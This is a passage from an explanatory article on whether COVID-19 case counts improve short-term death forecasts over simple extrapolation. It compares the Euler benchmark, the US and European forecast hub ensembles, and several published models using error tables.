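Case counts can also lead models to predict a turning point in deaths that does not occur. In November 2020, several models predicted that German deaths would level off because total cases had stopped rising a few weeks earlier. But cases were still increasing among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die, and deaths kept rising. Most models did not account for the ages of infected people and greatly underestimated the increase in deaths in the week ending 19 December.

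## Whether case-based forecasts beat simple extrapolation of deaths

Case counts are useful for forecasting deaths only if they improve on a forecast that extends the recent trend in deaths. Beating a forecast of no change isn't enough, because when deaths are rising or falling steadily, that is easy to do without case data.

### Ways to extrapolate deaths

The choice of extrapolation method matters little for forecasts one week ahead but a great deal by four weeks. Suppose weekly deaths have just risen from 900 to 1,000. A no-change forecast gives 1,000 for every coming week. A straight line adds 100 a week, giving 1,100 next week and 1,400 in four weeks. Constant percentage growth gives 1,111 next week and 1,524 in four weeks.

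A single weekly change can be mostly reporting noise, so statisticians usually estimate a smooth trend first. In *COVID-19 short-term forecasts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020) forecast deaths this way for dozens of countries and US states, without using case data. Their method automatically selects straight lines to fit one stretch of data at a time, then averages all the lines into a trend. It extends the trend cautiously, because simply continuing such a flexible curve would make the forecasts swing wildly. It also forecasts deviations from the trend and allows for a weekly reporting pattern.

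On 23 December 2020, the method forecast about 16,900 more American deaths by 30 December with its default settings, and 14,100 when averaged over many settings. CDC's series, which differs slightly from the Johns Hopkins counts used for the forecasts, shows about 16,000 deaths for that week, so the first forecast was 6% too high and the second 12% too low. Assuming that deaths would continue at CDC's pre-Christmas average would have given a total 17% too high, but one holiday week is too little evidence to judge the method.

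Extrapolating a trend can't predict when the trend will change. In March 2020, Castle and colleagues noted that some of their forecasts were becoming too high, as they had expected once growth slowed.

### When cases should help most

During steady growth, cases and deaths rise at the same rate, so a case-based forecast and a constant-growth forecast agree. Case counts add information only when their trend has changed and the trend in deaths has not yet followed.

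The earlier worked example shows how much this can matter. In it, daily cases grow by about 5% a day, peak at 2,718 and then fall as fast as they rose. Of these cases, 2% die, after 10, 20 or 30 days. Ten days after cases peak, there are 35.1 deaths a day, still rising by 5% a day. The table compares forecasts made on that day.

| Forecast | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead | 20 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
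| No change | 35.1 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| Straight line (last week's rise) | 45.4 | 55.8 | 64.7 |
| Constant growth | 49.8 | 70.6 | 95.4 |
| Fixed lag of 20 days | 49.8 | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| Convolution | 40.1 | 39.1 | 35.1 |
| Expected deaths | 40.1 | 39.1 | 35.1 |

The convolution forecast is exact only because the example supplies the true case fatality ratio (CFR) and delays, and because cases keep falling as the forecast assumes. The no-change forecast does well by luck, since deaths peak and then return to their starting level. The forecasts that continue the rise get worse each day. The constant-growth forecast is 24% too high after a week and 172% too high after 20 days.

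The fixed-lag forecast is no better than assuming constant growth one week ahead, because it uses cases from 13 days before the forecast is made, when they were still rising. It does better at longer horizons, where it uses cases from after the peak.

Case counts should therefore improve death forecasts little at one week ahead, because deaths have had little time to change and irregular reporting causes much of the error. They should help most at two or three weeks ahead, just after cases have started to rise or fall. At longer horizons, the advantage should shrink unless the forecaster can predict future cases well.

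### The Euler benchmark

The best-known challenge to the complex models came from a forecast that continues the current rate of change. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2021), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, named it after Leonhard Euler's method for solving differential equations, which steps forward along the current slope. Their rule is:

deaths *k* weeks ahead = latest deaths + *k* × (latest smoothed deaths − smoothed deaths a week earlier)

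The smoothed series is the one that minimises:

sum of (deaths − smoothed deaths)² + λ × sum of (change in smoothed deaths from one step to the next)²

The smoothed series follows the counts closely when λ is small, but is almost flat when λ is very large, so the rule then forecasts no change.

They compared this rule with the American ensemble that the CDC published. The 2022 version of *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts* adds later American data and the European ensemble. The table gives the sum of the absolute errors in weekly deaths over each period.

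| Forecasts | Euler | No change | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2020 to June 2021, 1 week ahead | 49,925 | 52,660 | 52,885 |
| US, data to January 2022, 1 week ahead | 93,645 | 94,108 | 84,870 |
| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022, 1 week ahead | 28,769 | 30,353 | 30,942 |
| US, June 2020 to June 2021, 4 weeks ahead | about 135,000 | not reported | 87,717 |

The Euler forecast and the ensemble were about equally accurate one week ahead, and which did better depended on the period. In the first year, the Euler forecast's total error was 6% lower than the ensemble's, and it was closer to the death count in 61% of weeks. Even the no-change forecast did as well as the ensemble. With data to January 2022, the Euler forecast's error was 10% higher, and it was closer in 49% of weeks.

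The European result is less clear because the paper is inconsistent about which forecast had the lower total error. It is the Euler forecast in the results section, which is the source of the table's totals, but the ensemble in the discussion. The Euler forecast was closer in only 36% of weeks. If the table's totals are right, the ensemble was usually better but had a few large misses.

Four weeks ahead, the ensemble was clearly better. Its total error in the first year was 35% lower, and with the later American data the Euler forecast was closer only 16% of the time. This fits the expectation that case counts help more at longer horizons, but the evidence is weak. A straight line extended four weeks overshoots whenever the trend turns, so an ensemble could beat it just by assuming that growth will slow.

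The comparison somewhat favored the Euler forecast. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher calculated it afterwards. They used only data for earlier dates, but apparently from a later download, so the forecast may have benefited from corrections. The Euler forecast also gave no ranges, which were a large part of the ensemble's value.

### The American hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected the forecasts behind the American ensemble. Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models, including the no-change baseline and the ensemble, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The table gives average weighted interval scores (WIS) for weekly deaths in the 50 states.

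| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| WIS of the no-change baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Lowest WIS of any model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Models with a lower WIS than the baseline | 11 | 19 |

Every model was less accurate four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Across the teams that forecast all 50 states, the error was about 76% higher. But the baseline lost accuracy faster, so the best model's advantage over it grew from 30% to 43%.

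With all four horizons combined, 18 of the other 27 models beat the baseline. The ensemble did best, with a relative WIS of 0.61, just ahead of the best single model at 0.63. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals contained 53%. The individual teams' 95% intervals contained between 31% and 93% of outcomes, depending on the model. The University of Southern California's SIkJα had a good relative WIS of 0.75, but its 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes. Los Alamos's COFFEE scored 0.85, with 83% coverage.

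These results favor the ensemble more than the Euler comparison does, for several reasons. The WIS scores a model's ranges as well as its central forecasts. The scores also combine all four horizons, and the ensemble's advantage was largest at the longer ones. State counts are also more erratic than national ones. When a state reported a large batch of old deaths, the no-change baseline predicted the same number again the next week. Most other models handled such batches adequately, so the baseline was easier to beat in the states.

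The hub's results can't show how much case data contributed, because 24 of the 28 models used case counts as an input. Seventeen of these models beat the baseline and seven did not, so using case data did not guarantee a good death forecast.

Apart from the baseline and the ensemble, only two models did not use case data. One was little more than a no-change forecast with some handling of outliers, and its relative WIS was 1.00. The other, PSI-DRAFT, scored 1.51, but its 95% intervals were so narrow that they contained only 34% of outcomes. Its poor score may be due more to these narrow intervals than to the lack of case data.

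The epiforecasts-ensemble1 model had the worst score, 3.17. According to Krymova and colleagues, this ensemble included a model that estimated deaths by a convolution of cases. Its 95% intervals still contained 87% of outcomes, so a few extreme forecasts probably caused most of the poor score. Because the score is for the whole ensemble, it doesn't show whether the convolution was at fault.

### Rising and falling deaths

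Models that used case data mostly failed to keep up with the start and end of each wave, which suggests that case data didn't give good warning of turns. Cramer and colleagues looked at selected states in four waves, from summer 2020 to the Delta wave in 2021. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

The bias was stronger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes in some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida. They contained at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

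The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for the week ending 5 December 2020. Bedford's rule came much closer than the ensemble to the national death count for that week, although most of the ensemble's members had the same case counts. Of 26 models, 15 also beat the ensemble's four-week forecasts for that week. The case counts signalled the rise in deaths, but the ensemble underestimated it because it took the median of its members' forecasts, and too few of them predicted a large enough rise.

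This is the strongest example of a case-based forecast beating a more cautious one. Conditions were ideal for using cases because they had risen quickly, the fatality ratio was fairly stable, and deaths had only begun to rise.

### The European hub

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a similar hub for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. Teams submitted 48 models. The ensemble scored better than 91% of participating models' forecasts of deaths and 83% of their forecasts of cases.

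The ensemble's performance declined at longer horizons for cases but stayed stable over four weeks for deaths. These scores compare models with one another, so a stable score doesn't mean the errors stayed the same size. Sherratt and colleagues recommend relying more on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks. Bracher and colleagues had found the same contrast in Germany and Poland, and attributed it to having a leading indicator for deaths but not for cases.

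Deaths also tend to change more smoothly than cases, because deaths among people infected at the same time are spread over several weeks. A smoother series is easier to extrapolate without other data, so the contrast between cases and deaths can't show how useful case counts are.

Both hubs scored death forecasts against the Johns Hopkins counts, which ended in March 2023. CDC's successor hub opened in November 2024 to collect forecasts of weekly hospital admissions rather than deaths.

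### A team that gave up on cases

Krymova and colleagues wanted one method for nearly 200 countries, but lagged cases failed to predict deaths in some of them, such as Egypt in late 2021. They thought vaccination was less of a problem than sudden changes in testing or reporting, because vaccination changes the fatality ratio slowly enough for forecasters to keep re-estimating it.

Their replacement separates each series of daily counts into a slow trend, a weekly reporting pattern and a remainder. It fits these in overlapping six-week windows, so the weekly pattern can change over time. It forecasts deaths by extending the latest slope of their trend. It uses a straight line when deaths are rising, to avoid overshooting, and a constant percentage decline when they are falling, so that the forecast never drops below zero.

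Krymova and colleagues compared this method's forecasts of deaths in 31 European countries with those of the European hub's ensemble and two teams that submitted regularly. They describe its performance one week ahead as comparable, but show the scores only as histograms. Like the Euler comparison, the result suggests that a careful extrapolation of deaths can perform about as well as more complex models one week ahead.

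They report much more detail for cases, which they forecast in the same way. Among the 80 countries with the most regular reporting, the method had a lower mean absolute error than a no-change forecast in 72 and a lower WIS in 71. In the European comparison, its WIS for cases was lower than the baseline's in 26 of 31 countries one week ahead and in 23 two weeks ahead. The method beat the no-change forecast when the trend was growing or shrinking by more than 3%, and did worse when the trend was flatter.

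Krymova and colleagues give no scores for the version they abandoned, so their results don't show that lagged cases would have forecast deaths less accurately. Their decision makes sense for a worldwide service, where one method has to cope with many unreliable testing systems. The same reasoning doesn't carry over to a forecaster working on a single country with steady testing.

### Adding cases to a model of deaths

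The cleanest test would be to run the same model with and without case data (an ablation) and compare the errors. Cramer and colleagues could not do this because the American hub collected only finished forecasts. They point out that comparing models with different inputs would be unreliable, because the models also differ in how their teams built them.

The closest published test is by Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020), in *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts*. They forecast total deaths in American counties from 22 March to 20 June 2020. One of their models, which they call the shared model, uses only past deaths, with the same coefficients for every county:

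expected total deaths tomorrow = exp[β₀ + β₁ × log(total deaths today + 1)]

To forecast further ahead, the model uses each day's prediction to calculate the next day's. An expanded version adds three terms inside the brackets, for total cases in the county, total cases in neighbouring counties and total deaths in neighbouring counties. For a forecast *k* days ahead, the model takes these extra figures from *k* days before each predicted day, so it does not have to forecast them.

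Altieri and colleagues also fitted a separate straight line to each county's last four days of deaths and combined it with the expanded model, giving more weight to whichever had recently been more accurate in that county. The table gives the average percentage error across counties with at least ten deaths, for the median day of the study.

| Model | 3 days | 5 days | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
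| Shared model, deaths only | 12.6% | 19.8% | 28.7% | 62.5% |
| Expanded model, with cases and neighbours | 9.6% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 31.2% |
| Straight line, deaths only | 9.4% | 14.3% | 18.6% | 33.2% |
| Straight line and expanded model combined | 8.2% | 12.2% | 15.1% | 26.5% |

The extra data reduced the shared model's error by 24% three days ahead, 35% seven days ahead and 50% fourteen days ahead. This is consistent with cases helping more as the forecast horizon approaches the delay between cases and deaths. However, the expanded model also used deaths in neighbouring counties, so the improvement is not due to cases alone.

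The expanded model did less well against the straight line. Using only four days of deaths from one county, the line matched the model's percentage error up to a week ahead and was only slightly worse at two weeks. Measured in deaths, the line was more accurate at every horizon, with an error of 25 deaths per county at 14 days compared with the model's 37. Much of the benefit of the extra data may therefore have come from correcting a poor model of deaths, which assumed the same pattern of growth everywhere.

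Combining the case-based forecast with the straight-line extrapolation worked better than using either alone. The combination's percentage error was 13% lower than the straight line's at three days and 20% lower at 14 days. Measured in deaths, its error was no lower at three days and 12% lower at 14 days. These gains are probably a fairer estimate of what the extra data added to a good extrapolation, though averaging any two different forecasts would produce some of the gain. All these percentages are for total deaths, which makes errors look smaller than they would for new deaths.

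The extra data made the worst forecasts worse. On the worst tenth of days, the expanded model's 14-day forecasts had an average error of more than 1,000%, compared with at least 225% for the shared model and 87% for the straight line. Some of these failures may have occurred because there was little data early in the epidemic on how cases and deaths were related.

Extrapolating deaths can also produce large errors when a batch of old deaths is added to the count at once. On 14 April 2020, New York added 3,778 probable deaths. Two weeks later, the combined forecast was off by an average of 92 deaths per county. The error would have been 30 without the added deaths. Using case counts doesn't remove this problem, because a batch of old deaths also inflates the lagged ratio.

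The comparison by Bosse and colleagues in Germany and Poland avoids some of these difficulties because it covers new deaths and a later period with more data. Their convolution of cases beat a deaths-only transmission model, but they didn't test the convolution against a straight line or a smoothed trend. Imperial College's combined forecasts usually beat a straight line, but two of the three models behind them used no case data.
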